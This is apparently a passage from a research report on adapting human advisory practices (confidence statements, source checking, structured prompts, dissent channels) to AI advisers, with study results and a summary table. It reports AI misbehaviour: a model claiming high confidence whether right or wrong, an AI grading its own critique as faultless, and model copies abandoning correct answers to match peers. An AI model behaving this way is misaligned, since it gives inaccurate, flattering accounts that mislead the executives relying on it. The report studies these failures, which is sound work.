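A model's own statement of confidence may be a poor guide to whether it is right. Jiang and colleagues had their advisers rate their confidence as high, medium or low, and counted these as 75, 50 and 25 per cent. An adviser that always said "high" would have a squared error of about 0.06 when it was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. GLM-4.6, one of the models tested, had errors of about 0.07 and 0.54, so it must have claimed high confidence more than nine times in ten, whether it was right or wrong. The questions were unusually hard, because they were ones on which another strong model disagreed with it, and newer models may be better. Still, an executive should judge a model's "high confidence"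 by how often it has been right when it said so, and ignore the phrase if nobody has measured this.

### Checking sources and grading reports

Analytic standards require a briefing to represent its sources correctly, and Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether models detect when a text does not. Some of the errors they planted misquoted a figure from a cited paper or reversed its conclusion. In astrophysics, these citation errors were the hardest kind to find. Skepthical, a system the researchers built, had to fetch and read the cited papers. It caught 47 per cent of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27 per cent.

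In machine learning, three systems that did not have to fetch the papers caught 58 to 60 per cent of the errors, compared with Skepthical's 53. The researchers think the models had already absorbed more of that literature in training. Intelligence reports are more like the astrophysics papers, since a secret cable can't have been in a model's training data. An agency that wants a model to check sources should make it open each one and still expect it to miss many errors.

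The CIA plans to have AI compare drafts with its tradecraft standards. It is unclear how closely a model's grades would match those of trained evaluators, or whether the reports it graded highly would be more accurate. The nearest evidence comes from forecasting tournaments. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) describes scores for the quality of forecasters' written explanations. The researchers started with thirty forecasts per question and tried averaging only some of them. Accuracy improved when they chose forecasters whose explanations were good on average or who had been accurate in the past, but hardly improved when they chose individual forecasts by the quality of their explanations.

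If this holds for intelligence reports, an executive would learn more from an office's average grade over a year than from the grade of the paper she is reading. Before relying on a model for such grades, an agency could have it grade the 64 Melbourne reports and compare its grades with those of the 15 people who have already scored them.

The model that grades a draft should probably not be the one that wrote it. In the trial with four reviewers, the AI gave its own critique an 8 and found no faults in it, but found several in critiques written by people.

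### Procedures written into the prompt

Staff can easily give a model structured techniques by writing the steps into its instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a referee's report on a paper with a 978-line prompt containing instructions on what to check and how.

| Share of planted errors found in astrophysics papers | One-sentence prompt | 978-line prompt |
|---|---|---|
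| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% |

The procedure greatly helped the weaker reviewers but barely helped the strongest one. This resembles Bishop's view that analytic standards improve the weakest work more than the best. The result also means that an agency should retest its procedures whenever it adopts a better model, since a long checklist may no longer be worth using.

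Small changes in the order of steps can matter more than length. In *RTLReviewBench*, asking for the reasoning before the verdict produced the largest improvement. Jiang and colleagues also used a structured technique, adapted from one that people use, to settle disagreements, and it helped weak judges more than debate did.

These results do not settle whether analysis of competing hypotheses makes a model more accurate. The problem of the four tribes would be a fair test because it has known answers. Researchers could give some models only the 12 facts and give others Heuer's eight steps as well. A model that can run code might be more accurate if it ignored the matrix and multiplied the probabilities. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments in which people who developed scenarios made less accurate predictions, so staff who want both a probability and scenarios from a model should ask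 for the probability first, and for the scenarios in a separate session.

### When one model disagrees with the others

A model may give up a correct opinion when others disagree, even though it has no career to protect. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and instructed some to hold a true belief and others a false one. The copies read a debate and then discussed it. Those in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time when the panel was free to disagree, and 54 per cent when it had to reach a consensus.

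When the panel was free to disagree, minority copies abandoned a correct answer 26 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 18 per cent of the time. Panels of seven showed the same pattern. It reversed when the researchers used models from different developers. In mixed panels of seven, 11 per cent of correct dissenters and 28 per cent of mistaken ones changed their answers. The researchers had assigned the beliefs, so models that reach their own conclusions might behave differently.

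Forcing the three-model panels to agree also lowered their share of correct group answers from 49 to 44 per cent. Panels that only voted did better, at 54 per cent. An agency that uses several models should therefore record each one's answer, probability and main reason before showing it the others' responses, and keep that record unchanged. If a model later switches to the others' answer, the executive can still see that it first disagreed and ask what new evidence changed its answer. The record would work much like the dissents that agencies print in a joint estimate.

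A model could also have a way to send a concern past the person using it. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot could have attached a note that the analyst could not delete, saying it was unsure what the cargo was. That would help only if the model could recognise when it was unsure, and GLM-4.6 apparently could not. It would also have to raise concerns rarely enough for commanders to read them. Carro and colleagues measured how panels answered questions, so it is unclear whether such notes would improve an executive's decisions.

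### Which practices carry over

The numbers in this table are the four outcome levels: whether the practice was followed (1), reasoning was rated better (2), judgments were more accurate (3) and decisions were better (4). Each entry gives the highest level that researchers measured, even if the result was poor.

| Practice | What it needs from the adviser | Does AI meet the need? | Human evidence | AI evidence |
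|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision memo with one recommendation | Something to lose, and the executive's aims | It has nothing to lose, and its aims are uncertain | 4, from Nutt's uncontrolled comparisons | 3, for a single adviser: a gain in one experiment with people and none in two |
| Analytic standards | An accurate account of sources and reasons | Partly: it can open sources, but its stated reasons may be incomplete | 2 | 2, for finding planted citation errors |
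| Structured techniques | Willingness to follow the steps | Yes | 3 for competing hypotheses, with no clear gain; 4 for premortems, in training | 3, for settling disagreements; unclear for competing hypotheses |
| Stated probabilities and scoring | Many forecasts from the same adviser | Yes, until the developer changes the model | 3 | 3 |
| Devil's advocates and competing advisers | Opposed aims, shared evidence and independent errors | It will argue any side, but models share errors | Mostly 2; 3 in a few experiments, with mixed results | 3: gains for people, mixed results for model judges |
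| Red cells and murder boards | Objections that are selective and that someone can check | Partly: it misses omissions and invents faults | Mainly case histories | 3, with model judges on programming and logic problems |
| Dissent channels | A willingness to keep disagreeing | Partly: correct models often give way to copies of themselves | 1, plus case histories | 3, for voting instead of forced agreement |
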